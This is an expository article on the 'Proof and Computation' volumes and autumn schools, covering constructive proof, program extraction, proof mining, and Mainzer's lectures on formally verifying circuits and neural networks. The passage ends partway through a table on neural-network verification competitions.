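# Klaus Mainzer's "Proof and Computation" volumes and the verification of AI

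## The autumn schools and the idea that a proof can be a program

*Proof and Computation* (2018) and *Proof and Computation II* (2021) collect articles on logic and the foundations of mathematics and computer science for graduate students and researchers. The philosopher Klaus Mainzer and the mathematical logicians Peter Schuster and Helmut Schwichtenberg edited both volumes for World Scientific. The books deal with the connection between proving and computing. A proof that an object exists can contain a method for finding it, which a computer can run as a program. A proof can also establish that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do.

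Mainzer wants to use these methods to make artificial intelligence, including self-driving cars, trustworthy. The argument for this appears mostly in his own introductions and lectures. The other chapters of the 2018 volume are works of logic on topics such as lambda terms and convex programming, and they don't offer a theory of safe AI.

### The editors and their school

Mainzer has been interested in constructivism since at least his 1973 doctoral thesis at Münster, *Mathematischer Konstruktivismus*. He later held a chair in the philosophy of science at the Technical University of Munich, and the European Academy of Sciences and Arts elected him president in November 2020. Schuster is a professor of mathematical logic at Verona and previously held posts in Munich and Leeds. His main interest, according to the University of Verona (2026), is extracting computational content from classical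 proofs, which are proofs that nobody wrote with computation in mind. Schwichtenberg is an emeritus of LMU Munich. *Research interests of Helmut Schwichtenberg* lists program extraction, which turns a formal proof into a program, and Minlog, the software that LMU's logic group develops for this purpose.

The three also run a yearly autumn school in Bavaria. Mainzer, Schuster and Schwichtenberg (2016), in *Autumn school "Proof and Computation"*, invited graduate students and young postdocs to Aurachhof, a house in Fischbachau near Munich, from 3 to 8 October 2016. The European Commission programme Correctness by Construction paid part of the cost, and the timetable included time for working groups on "the vision of constructing correct programs from proofs". Later schools met in Herrsching, also near Munich, in 2017, 2019, 2023 and 2025, and at Aurachhof in the even years except 2020, when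 the organisers cancelled the meeting, according to a notice from LMU Munich. Two days of online talks replaced it in September 2021. In his abstract for those talks, published in the European Academy of Sciences and Arts' *Autumn school "Proof and Computation"* (2021), Mainzer connected constructive mathematics with the problems of AI technology and cited both volumes. LMU Munich's *Autumn school "Proof and Computation"* (2026) announced the tenth school for 13 to 19 September 2026, with the same subjects as before and an added evening lecture on reliable AI. Mainzer's recent courses at the school have also been on AI.

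The 2018 volume comes close to being the proceedings of the first school. Eight people lectured in 2016: Mainzer, Josef Berger, Laura Crosilla, Hajime Ishihara, Kenji Miyamoto, Masahiko Sato, Stan Wainer and Andreas Abel. All but Abel have a chapter in the book. Abel taught Agda, a system for writing and checking formal proofs, but the book instead has an introduction to Minlog by Franziskus Wiesnet. The only other chapter author who did not lecture in 2016 is Gregor Svindland, who wrote a chapter with Berger and taught at the 2017 school. The description of Mainzer, Schuster and Schwichtenberg's *Proof and Computation* (2018) lists the same five areas, in the same order, as Miyamoto's *Autumn school "Proof and Computation"* (2016), from predicative foundations (mathematics without certain circular definitions) to financial mathematics.

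### What a constructive proof has to deliver

A constructive proof that something exists also gives a method for finding it, which many ordinary proofs do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* illustrates the difference with the well-known question of whether there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, then a = b = √2 is such a pair. If it is irrational, then a = √2^√2 and b = √2 is such a pair, because (√2^√2)^√2 = √2² = 2. One of the two pairs must work, so suitable numbers exist, but the argument doesn't show which pair it is. A constructive proof has to produce a specific pair, such as a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, for which a^b is exactly 3.

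Proofs by contradiction often leave the same gap. They assume that no object of the desired kind exists, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there must be one. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". Constructive mathematicians reject the step from "it is impossible that there is no such object" to "here is one", but they still accept some arguments that end in a contradiction. For example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 is a fraction and derives an absurdity. This proof is constructive because "√2 is not a fraction" means only that the assumption leads to an absurdity.

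Under this strict standard, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement either holds or fails, is no longer generally valid, because a constructive proof of it would have to decide every statement. Some simple facts about numbers can no longer be proved either, such as that every real number is either zero or different from zero. Any endless string of 0s and 1s that a computer program generates can be read as the binary digits of a number x between 0 and 1, and x is zero exactly when the string contains no 1. A constructive proof would therefore supply an algorithm that determines, for every such string, whether a 1 ever appears. The string could record a search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so the algorithm would also settle Goldbach's conjecture. Computability theory shows that no such algorithm exists. A related practical problem arises when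 numerical software rounds a very small positive number down to 0.

Constructive mathematicians therefore define each logical word by what a proof must contain. This reading is named after L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical object exists only if somebody can construct it in thought, and Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov, who worked out the idea in the early 1930s. The table lists the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov reading of each word and the kind of data that corresponds to each sort of proof.

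| Statement | What a proof consists of | Corresponding type |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | a proof of A together with a proof of B | pairs, A × B |
| A or B | a proof of A or a proof of B, with a label showing which | labelled alternatives, A + B |
| A implies B | a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B | functions, A → B |
| for all x in D, P(x) | a method that turns any element d of D into a proof of P(d) | functions whose output type depends on the input, Π |
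| there exists x in D with P(x) | an element d of D together with a proof of P(d) | pairs whose second type depends on the first part, Σ |

"Not A" has no row of its own because it means that A implies an absurdity, which has no proof. The √2 example fails the condition in the row for "or" because the label is missing.

In *From Proof Theory to Machine Learning*, the slides of a 2019 lecture, Mainzer identifies a weakness in this reading, which relies on the notion of a "construction" or "method" without explaining it. To address this, Kurt Gödel replaced that notion in 1958 with a more definite and less abstract one, the computable functional, which is a function that may take other functions as inputs. The third column of the table reflects a different solution, which treats the methods as programs.

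### Proofs as programs

The match between the second and third columns is the Curry-Howard correspondence. Haskell Curry discovered it for "implies", and William Howard extended it to the other logical words in 1969. It links natural deduction to the typed lambda calculus. Natural deduction is a way of writing proofs in which one makes assumptions and later discharges them. The typed lambda calculus is a bare notation for functions in which every expression has a type, much as a variable in a programming language may have the type "integer". A proof corresponds to a program, and the statement proved corresponds to the program's type.

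For example, to prove "if A, then if B, then A", we assume A and then B, and A follows from the first assumption. The corresponding program, λa.λb.a, takes an input a, then an input b, and returns a. Each assumption in the proof corresponds to an input of the program. Modus ponens, the rule for deriving B from "A implies B" and A, corresponds to applying a function to an input: if f has the type A → B and a has the type A, then f(a) has the type B.

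In the 1970s Per Martin-Löf built a full formal language on this principle, intuitionistic type theory, in which a statement is a type and its proofs are the members of that type. Such a type can say far more than "integer". For division with remainder, the type describes a program that takes two numbers m and n and a proof that m is greater than 0, and returns a quotient q, a remainder r and a proof that mq + r = n. Requiring a proof that m is greater than 0 prevents anyone from calling the program with m = 0. A type of this kind is already a specification. Every program in the language also halts, which is unusual for a programming language but necessary here, because a program that ran forever would never produce a proof.

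Mainzer's example in the slides is the theorem that there are arbitrarily large primes:

∀m ∈ ℕ ∃n ∈ ℕ (m < n ∧ Prime(n))

Read as a type, this becomes

Πm:ℕ. Σn:ℕ. (m < n) × Prime(n)

and describes functions that take a number m and return a triple (n, (p, q)). Here n is the prime that the theorem promises, p is the evidence that it exceeds m, and q is the evidence that it really is prime. The example is not original to Mainzer. It stands in almost the same words in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016), by Dybjer and Palmgren.

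The type states the task, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes supplies a function that performs it. Given m, the function computes m! + 1, where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. It then tries the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a number n that divides m! + 1 without remainder. This n is prime, because any smaller factor of n, apart from 1, would also divide m! + 1, and the search would have stopped there. It is also greater than m, because every number from 2 to m divides m! and so leaves remainder 1 when it divides m! + 1. For m = 4, m! + 1 is 25. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 each leave remainder 1, and 5 divides 25, so the function returns 5 with proofs that 4 < 5 and that 5 is prime.

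For m = 11, the same function returns 39,916,801, although the next prime is 13. The answer is correct because the theorem guarantees only a larger prime, not the next one, and sets no limit on how long the search takes. Guaranteeing the next prime requires proving a stronger theorem.

Textbooks often present Euclid's argument instead as a proof by contradiction, which starts by supposing that there is a largest prime. Dybjer and Palmgren point out that this version is not constructive, since it does not explicitly give a larger prime. It is easy to make constructive, because it usually uses the number m! + 1 anyway. The computational content of other proofs is much harder to find, and logicians have developed special techniques for recovering it.

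### Proof assistants and their kernels

If a statement is a type, then checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type, which a computer can do mechanically. Proof assistants are programs built for this work. Mainzer's slides focus on Coq, which was renamed Rocq in 2025. Its users define functions, state theorems or specifications, and build proofs step by step. They can also extract programs into ordinary languages such as OCaml and Haskell. Georges Gonthier used Coq to check a proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ).

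After NuPrl, an older system, ran its first constructive proof as a program, its designer, Robert Constable, wrote to tell Errett Bishop, whose 1967 book had rebuilt much of analysis constructively. The letter came back unopened because Bishop had died.

Trust in such a system depends on its kernel, a relatively small piece of code that checks every step of the finished proof. Users may find the proof by hand, with a search program or in any other way. A faulty search program can waste time, but the kernel would reject any faulty proof it produced. A fault in the kernel itself could let a false theorem through, so designers keep kernels short enough for people to examine. This principle is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, and LMU Munich's programme for the 2024 school lists a course on it by Freek Wiedijk.

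The kernel cannot check that a theorem is the one its author intended. If somebody formalising the example about primes types m ≤ n instead of m < n, a function that returns 5 when m is 5 will pass every check, and the user will have a certified program for the wrong task.

Using a proof assistant does not make a proof constructive either. Isabelle and Lean, two other widely used systems, accept the law of excluded middle, and most of the mathematics written in Lean relies on it. Their kernels check such proofs as strictly as constructive ones, but only constructive proofs reliably yield a program that computes the object proved to exist.

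### Mainzer's appeal to Leibniz

Mainzer traces this work back to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who imagined a *mathesis universalis*, a universal science with a formal language in which people could express their reasoning as calculation and have a machine check it. In *From Mathesis Universalis to Provability, Computability, and Constructivity*, Mainzer (2019) calls for reviving that project as modern proof theory.

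Only part of what Leibniz hoped for from calculation can be revived. He distinguished an art of judging whether a claim is true from an art of finding new truths, and Mainzer's slides translate the two into the language of Alan Turing's theory of computation. The art of judging becomes decidability, where a machine answers yes or no in every case, and the art of finding becomes enumerability, where a machine lists all the correct answers one after another. Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop, and it follows that no machine can decide every mathematical question. A machine can, however, check any finished formal proof, and it can run through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the given statement, if one exists. A proof assistant's kernel does the checking, so Leibniz's hope has been met for arguments that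 somebody has already written out in full.

Leibniz also wanted *theoria cum praxi*, theory joined to practice, and Mainzer uses this idea to move from logic to engineering. In *Proof and Computation*, he compares the steps of a formal derivation with those of an industrial process, and argues that people should prove software and hardware correct before using them, citing past flaws in the microchips of space rockets and medical equipment. The steps are comparable, but a derivation starts from an exactly stated theorem, and someone still has to write that statement for a factory or a car in traffic.

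## The 2018 volume and how programs and bounds are drawn from proofs

The 2018 volume deals mostly with mathematics, where exact statements are available from the start. It has eight chapters.

| Author | Chapter | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Mainzer | Proof and Computation | a survey of computability and proof, from Turing machines to analog computers |
| Josef Berger and Gregor Svindland | Constructive Convex Programming | minimising convex (bowl-shaped) functions by constructive means |
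| Laura Crosilla | Exploring Predicativity | mathematics that never defines an object by way of a collection to which it already belongs |
| Hajime Ishihara | Constructive Functional Analysis | a constructive theory of spaces whose points are often functions |
| Kenji Miyamoto | Program Extraction | turning formal proofs into programs |
| Masahiko Sato | The Data Structures of the Lambda Terms | ways of representing the expressions of the lambda calculus |
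| Stan Wainer | Provable (and Unprovable) Computability | which programs a given set of axioms can prove to halt on every input |
| Franziskus Wiesnet | Introduction to Minlog | a practical guide to the proof assistant, with worked examples |

### Mainzer's opening chapter

Mainzer's chapter takes up 52 of the book's 291 pages. It starts with Turing machines and ends with idealised analog computers that accept exact real numbers as inputs. His main claim is that "Proofs are more than verifications of theorems!" Logical analysis of a proof can produce a procedure, or a limit on how long a search must run, that is not stated in the theorem.

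Mainzer also argues that constructivity comes in degrees. Some proofs contain a complete algorithm, others yield only a bound, and some theorems need principles that no Turing machine could carry out. He concludes that digital computation can capture only parts of the mathematics of real numbers. He links the search for the weakest sufficient assumptions to William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher who preferred explanations with as few abstract principles as possible.

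In a single remark in the chapter's introduction, after mentioning the security of banks and governments on the internet, Mainzer calls for rigorous proofs and tests to avoid a future with "overwhelming computational power running out of control". He does not specify there which systems he means or what someone would have to prove about them, and the chapter then turns to computability and proof theory. No chapter title in the book concerns AI. The book contributes methods to Mainzer's later argument, above all program extraction and proof mining.

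### How Minlog turns a proof into a program

Program extraction starts from a formal proof. In Minlog, which dates from the 1990s, a user states a goal and enters commands such as "assume", which adds a premise to the list of available facts, and "use", which applies one of those facts. Minlog builds the full derivation from these commands. Its logic leaves out the law of excluded middle.

In his autumn school lecture *Program extraction in higher-order logic*, Ulrich Berger (2025) explained that the finished proof yields a program, a type for the program, and a second formal proof, called the soundness proof, that the program does what the theorem requires. In Minlog, the program is called the extracted term and is an expression in the system's own language.

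The method relies on realizability, which Stephen Kleene introduced in 1945. A term realizes a statement if it supplies the data that a constructive proof of the statement must contain. In *Logic for exact real arithmetic*, Schwichtenberg and Wiesnet (2019) treat each statement as a problem and its realizer as a solution. They prove soundness, meaning that every extracted term realizes the theorem it comes from, and describe a Minlog tool that automatically generates the soundness proof for each extracted term.

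One example is the theorem that every natural number n is either 2k or 2k + 1 for some k. A realizer for it is a program that takes n and returns k with a label, "even" if n = 2k and "odd" if n = 2k + 1. The usual proof is by induction. We prove the statement for 0, then show that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1.

- For 0, we take k = 0, because 0 = 2 · 0.
- If n = 2k, then n + 1 = 2k + 1. The same k works, and the label changes to "odd".
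- If n = 2k + 1, then n + 1 = 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1). Now k + 1 works, and the label changes to "even".

The corresponding program f has one line for each of these steps:

- f(0) = (0, even)
- f(n + 1) = (k, odd) if f(n) = (k, even)
- f(n + 1) = (k + 1, even) if f(n) = (k, odd)

Induction has become recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller input. To calculate f(3), the program needs f(2), which needs f(1), which needs f(0). It then works back up from f(0) to f(3), getting (0, even), (0, odd), (1, even) and (1, odd). The last pair means that 3 = 2 · 1 + 1. Licata uses the same example in *Univalence from a Computer Science Point-of-View* and points out that the proof is a program that halves a number, rounding down, and reports the number's parity.

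Equations such as 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1) do not appear in the program because they don't calculate anything. They are used in the soundness proof, which is also an induction. f(0) is correct because 0 = 2 · 0, and if f(n) is correct, the equations show that f(n + 1) is correct too.

Users can also mark parts of a theorem that the program should ignore. In *Introduction to Minlog*, in the 2018 volume, Wiesnet proves that every even number n equals m + m for some m. Evidence that n is even consists of a start at 0 followed by steps of 2. Wiesnet marks n itself as non-computational, so the extracted program receives only this evidence. The program starts at 0 and adds 1 for every step. The evidence for 6 has three steps, so the program returns 3.

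The soundness proof reduces how much software a user has to trust. In Rocq, a proof is already a program and extraction resembles compilation. Berger quotes Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau's warning that users of this extraction must trust the extraction software as well as the kernel and the compiler. Minlog's soundness proof covers the extracted term, but users who want speed usually translate the term into the programming language Haskell. *Extracting verified decision procedures* treats this translation as a separate step, so the soundness proof does not automatically cover the Haskell program.

 

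Keeping the term in Minlog's own language also lets users prove further properties of the program there and reuse it in later proofs, as *Extracting verified decision procedures* (2015) describes. They have to watch for unproved assumptions, however. Wiesnet's chapter has a section on "cheating" with the command "admit", which turns the current goal into an assumption and treats it as proved, so users can "prove" any statement with it.

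The choice of proof also affects the speed of the program. For n = 1,000,000, the function f above calls itself a million times. Wiesnet (2025), in *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory*, compares this way of building numbers, by adding 1 repeatedly, with a binary one. The binary version starts from 1 and repeatedly appends a digit 0 or 1, which turns p into 2p or 2p + 1. Every number above 1 is then built as 2k or 2k + 1, so a program can read the parity from the last digit and k from the remaining digits. However, many proofs become longer because the two digits need separate cases.

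Wiesnet combined both representations to formalise several theorems of number theory and extract Haskell programs from them. One is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, that every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes. Another concerns Fermat's factorisation method, which factorises an odd number by writing it as a difference of two squares. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 · 13. Wiesnet found no earlier formalisation of this method in Agda, Isabelle, Lean, Rocq or two other systems.

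### Proof mining and the Dialectica interpretation

Minlog can also extract programs from some non-constructive proofs after transforming them, according to the University of Munich's *The Minlog System*. But most published proofs are both informal and non-constructive. Proof mining is the analysis of such proofs, usually by hand, to obtain bounds or algorithms that are not explicit in them.

Georg Kreisel proposed the idea in the 1950s as the "unwinding of proofs". Until then, logicians had used proof theory largely to show that axiom systems were free of contradictions. In *Proof Theory and Core Mathematics*, Ulrich Kohlenbach describes how Kreisel shifted the emphasis towards finding new information in proofs that something exists. From the 1990s, Kohlenbach and his students and collaborators developed this into a systematic method. *Further quantitative moduli around uniform convexity*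 (Sipoş, 2026) lists results in fields including approximation theory, commutative algebra and probability.

A central tool is Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, which takes its name from the journal that published it in 1958. It converts a statement A into the form

∃x ∀y A*(x, y),

where A* contains no further "for all" or "there exists". We can think of x as the information that a proof of A should supply, and of y as a possible counterexample to it. If B has the corresponding form ∃u ∀v B*(u, v), then interpreting "A implies B" means finding two functions, F and G, such that for all x and v:

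if A*(x, G(x, v)), then B*(F(x), v).

The function F turns information for A into information for B. G works in the other direction, turning a counterexample v to F(x) into a counterexample G(x, v) to x. G also identifies the one instance of A that is enough to establish a given instance of B. This is useful for analysing proofs by contradiction, which often assume far more than they need.

For a non-constructive proof, logicians first replace statements such as "there is an x" with ones that are easier to prove constructively, such as "it is impossible that there is no x", and then apply Gödel's interpretation. The result can be computationally weaker than the original theorem.

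### Convergence without a computable rate

A sequence a(0), a(1), a(2), ... that never increases and always stays between 0 and 1 must converge. So for every ε > 0, there is a point after which the sequence falls by no more than ε in total. A rate of convergence is a function that gives such a point for each ε. Ernst Specker showed in 1949 that a computable sequence of this kind may have no computable rate of convergence. *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) states this result for increasing sequences.

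We can construct an example from Turing's halting problem. We number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and run them side by side. The sequence starts at 1 and falls by 1/2^(i+1) when program i stops. These reductions total at most 1, so the sequence never falls below 0, and a computer can calculate each term. If the sequence had a computable rate of convergence, we could find a point after which it falls by less than 1/2^(i+1) in total. If program i had not stopped by then, it never would, because stopping would cause a larger fall. We could therefore use the rate to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

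*Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) explains that the obstacle is the sequence's unpredictability, whatever its speed. We cannot tell whether another large fall is coming, however many terms we calculate.

Proof mining can still extract a bound for a weaker statement. If the sequence did not converge, then for some ε there would be a later fall of more than ε after every n. A function g could give the distance from n to a place where the sequence has fallen that far. The weaker statement rules out every such g:

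For every ε > 0 and every function g from natural numbers to natural numbers, there is an n with a(n) − a(n + g(n)) ≤ ε.

This property is called metastability. Because the sequence never increases, it changes by at most ε over the whole stretch from n to n + g(n). A suitable n is always among the first ⌈1/ε⌉ numbers in the list that starts at 0 and follows each number m with m + g(m). Here ⌈1/ε⌉ means 1/ε rounded up.

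For example, let ε = 1/4 and g(n) = n + 1. Each step goes from n to 2n + 1, so the four candidates are 0, 1, 3 and 7. If all of them failed, the sequence would fall by more than 1/4 on each of the stretches from place 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 7 and 7 to 15. These stretches do not overlap, so the total fall from a(0) to a(15) would be more than 1. This is impossible because both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The same argument works for any ε and g, because ⌈1/ε⌉ falls of more than ε would add up to more than 1.

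The candidates depend only on ε and g, so the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 7 work for every sequence of this kind, including the one built from the halting problem. In *Metastable convergence theorems* (2011), Avigad, Dean and Rute trace the example to Kreisel and note that Ben Green and Terence Tao used a variation of the idea to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (2026) gave a formal justification for why such bounds are widely available in non-constructive proofs about random sequences.

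A metastable bound gives no information about the sequence after the stable stretch ends. For example, a sequence might equal 1 for its first million terms and 0 from then on. With g(n) = n + 1, the first candidate, 0, succeeds because a(0) and a(1) are both 1. With g(n) = 2,000,000, the candidate 0 fails, but the next candidate, 2,000,000, succeeds. We can ask for a stable stretch of any length, but we have to choose the length in advance.

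### Reverse mathematics

Ordinary convergence follows from metastability only with the help of a non-constructive principle, which reverse mathematics can identify. This field works backwards from a theorem to the axioms it needs. In Mainzer's definition, an axiom system S is equivalent to a theorem T over a base system S′ if S proves T, and S′ together with T proves S. The second condition shows that S is no stronger than necessary. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) proves that the statement "every bounded, metastable sequence of reals converges" is equivalent to the limited principle of omniscience. By this principle, every endless string of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. A constructive proof of the principle would require the impossible algorithm from the earlier example about Goldbach's conjecture.

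### A new bound for self-avoiding walks

*Quantitative sub-ballisticity of self-avoiding walk on ℤᵈ* (Arikök, Panagiotis and colleagues, 30 October 2026) shows how proof mining works on a current research problem. The paper studies self-avoiding walks, which are paths on a grid that never visit the same point twice. Scientists first used them to model polymer chains. Hugo Duminil-Copin and Alan Hammond had proved that long self-avoiding walks rarely travel far compared with their length. For every v > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, for large enough n, at most a fraction e^(−εn) of the walks with n steps reach a distance of vn. Their proof did not show how to calculate ε.

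One part of the proof was an argument by contradiction about the pieces that make up certain paths. The new paper's version assumes that these pieces have a finite average length. It follows that an endless chain of random pieces has a positive probability of staying inside a certain cone, but also that this probability is zero, so the average length must be infinite. This does not yet show how long the pieces have to be before they push the average above a given number v.

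Arikök and colleagues used the Dialectica interpretation to find finite versions of the two conflicting conclusions. Both assume that the average is at most v when pieces beyond some cutoff count as zero. The first version gives a lower bound, p(v), on the probability that a chain of any finite length stays in the cone, with a cutoff that depends on that length. The second gives, for any δ > 0, a length at which this probability is below δ. If we set δ = p(v) and apply both to a chain of that length, using the larger of the two cutoffs, the probability must be both at least p(v) and below p(v), which is impossible. The average up to this cutoff therefore exceeds v. The cutoff grows at most doubly exponentially in v.

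From this they calculated an explicit ε and showed that a path with n steps very probably stays within a distance of n/exp(c log* n), for some constant c > 0. Here log* n is the number of times you must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. It is at most 4 for every number with up to 1.6 million digits, so the bound improves on n extremely slowly. Still, it is the first quantitative improvement of Duminil-Copin and Hammond's result on these grids. Krachun and Panagiotis had already proved a much stronger bound, of order n/log n, for the hexagonal lattice, but their method relies on special features of that lattice.

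Logic helped the team divide the proof into parts and state them in a form that fitted together again, but they still needed new ideas from probability theory to find the bounds. An earlier version of their argument used a finite form of the law of large numbers and gave a cutoff that was a tower of exponentials. They reduced this to a double exponential by replacing the law with a more direct argument that reflects a path back into the cone whenever it leaves.

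## Mainzer's 2019 lectures on verifying circuits, neural networks and cars

In two 2019 lectures, Mainzer extends these methods to AI. *From Proof Theory to Proof Assistants* begins with type theory, then covers a Coq proof about a network switch, neural networks and self-driving cars. *From Proof Theory to Machine Learning* covers the same topics in the same order, with more on software testing and causal models.

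### Accidents, testing and proof

Both lectures begin with three disasters that Mainzer attributes to unverified software. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, an Ariane 5 rocket crashed in 1996, and software on the Boeing 737 Max failed in 2019.

The loss of Ariane 5 supports the case for verification better than the 737 Max crashes do. Ariane 5 was lost because a number grew too large for the space the program gave it, in code that engineers had reused from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. Trying to prove that the number would always fit on Ariane 5's flight path would have exposed the fault. On the 737 Max, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The software largely did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met their specification could have succeeded without preventing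 the crashes.

Mainzer objects that machine learning is "akin to testing", which is not enough for safety-critical systems. Developers train a network on one finite set of examples and judge it on another, which leaves its behavior on other inputs unchecked. Mainzer ranks methods of checking software by accuracy, with ad hoc testing at the bottom and theorem proving at the top. In model-based testing, which ranks just below theorem proving, a tool generates inputs from a formal model of the system, runs the program on them and checks that the model allows each output. Mainzer wants to combine these methods with causal learning, and accepts that cost and delivery dates limit how much checking a company will do.

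### The proof about a network switch

The main worked example in both lectures is the Fairisle switch, which researchers at the University of Cambridge designed, built and used. It passes data from four input ports to four output ports. *Certifying Circuits in Type Theory* (Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec, 2002) concentrates on the switch's arbitration unit, which decides which input goes first when several request the same output. The inputs take turns, so if input 2 had the most recent turn, the unit tries 3, then 0, then 1, and then 2 again.

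A circuit like this turns an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of outputs, so it has no final answer to check. Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec model it as a Mealy machine, which consists of sets of inputs, outputs and states, and two functions. Both functions take the current input and state. One gives the next state and the other gives the output.

They describe each circuit twice. The structural machine follows the gates and registers, and the behavioural machine expresses what the designers want. The circuit is correct if both machines always produce the same outputs from the same inputs. To prove this, it is enough to find a relation R between their states that meets three conditions:

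- R holds between the two starting states.
- If R holds between two states, both machines give the same output for every input.
- If R holds between two states, it still holds after both machines process the same input.

The outputs then agree at the first step, and R still holds, so they agree at the second step, and so on for every later step. Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec proved a slightly stronger general theorem, which also allows assumptions about the inputs, and used it for every part of the circuit.

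For example, suppose one machine stores only the parity p of the ones it has seen (0 for even, 1 for odd) and outputs the new parity. Another counts the ones modulo 4, so its state c runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and it outputs the parity of the new count. They behave as follows on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Input | New p | New c | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
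| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Let R be the relation "p is the parity of c", which holds at the start. An input of 0 changes neither state, and an input of 1 flips both p and the parity of c, including when c goes from 3 back to 0. So R holds after every step, and the outputs always match. The relation "p = c" also holds at the start, but it fails after two ones, when p is 0 and c is 2. Finding a relation that every step preserves is the creative part of such a proof.

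In the real circuit, the timing unit has two registers, each holding true or false, and its behavioural machine has the states start, wait and route. The machine waits for a signal that a new frame of data has begun, then for a request from one of the inputs, and then switches its output on for one time unit. The relation matches the start state with (false, false), the wait state with (false, true) and the route state with (true, true). The circuit never reaches (true, false) from any of these three pairs.

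Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec also proved that engineers can replace a verified part with its behavioural machine when they verify the larger circuit. The arbitration unit has three main parts, and its overall behavioural machine needs only five kinds of state. The whole development is about 13,000 lines long, including general tools and a separate study of arithmetic circuits, and is still available as the Rocq Prover package *coq-fairisle*.

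The designers had described the intended behaviour in ordinary language. Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec had to translate that description into a machine, and Coq could not check the translation. Other teams had formalised the same description differently.

Mainzer concedes that proof assistants have had only "restricted practical applications" and do not yet cope with the growing complexity of industry. He cites a Paris metro line verified with Coq as a success, but the attribution to Coq appears to be a mistake. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how engineers developed the safety software for the driverless line 14 with the B method, which refines an abstract specification into code and requires a proof at each step. The line is still a good example of formal proof in industry. Mainzer's concession is also fair, since verifying an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines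 of C took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*).

### From automata to neural networks

Mainzer extends verification to AI using three results that match types of neural network to types of machine. Stephen Kleene showed in 1956 that networks of on/off units with whole-number weights correspond to finite automata, machines with finitely many states. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, correspond to Turing machines if their weights are rational, and to something more powerful if their weights are arbitrary real numbers. Since Coq can represent automata, Mainzer concludes that it could "in principle" verify neural networks.

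The switch proof needed both a structural machine and a behavioural one. Kleene's result turns a network into a structural machine, but somebody still has to supply the behavioural machine, which specifies what the network should do.

Size is a further problem, since a network of n on/off units can have 2^n states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. A proof does not have to list them all. The parity argument above works unchanged for a counter modulo 2^300, which has just as many states, because we know what the counter is for and can see which feature of its state matters. The switch's designers likewise gave each module a job. But training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and nobody assigns purposes to its parts, so there is no obvious relation to try.

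No general method can decide whether a recurrent network with rational weights will ever output 1, because such a method would also solve Turing's halting problem. Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) has a section on a related undecidability theorem. The halting problem argument does not rule out a proof about a particular network. It also assumes that units can store numbers of unlimited length. A network on a real computer has a fixed number of bits, so it is a finite automaton, though an enormous one.

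Mainzer suggests that even networks with real-number weights could be verified in an extension of Coq, but gives no example. Such a weight could hold infinitely many digits of information, which no physical device can store, so these networks matter more to the theory of computation than to product safety.

Feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers only once, are easier. Many of them use the function ReLU(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Bollig shows that a general procedure can decide a broad class of questions about ReLU networks, but that even simple questions about which outputs are possible are NP-hard. To see why, take a logical condition "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

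1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. A network can add up many such expressions, so asking whether it can reach the maximum total means asking whether all the conditions can hold together. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for that problem.

### What neural-network verifiers can prove

Most researchers who verify networks use specialised tools instead of Coq. These tools calculate limits on the output and divide the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. One of Bollig's examples is a network that computes the larger of two numbers x and y as

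ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x and y lie between 0 and 1. Each of the first two terms is at most 1 and the third is 0, but this only shows that the output is at most 2. So we split the range of y. If y is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. If y is at least 0.5, the first is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. The output is at most 1.5 in both cases, which completes the proof. Splitting the range into k equal pieces would show that the output is at most 1 + 1/k, but in a network with thousands of inputs the number of cases can grow very quickly.

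An annual competition measures the progress of such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when the competition had 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. The table shows some of the tasks.

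| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
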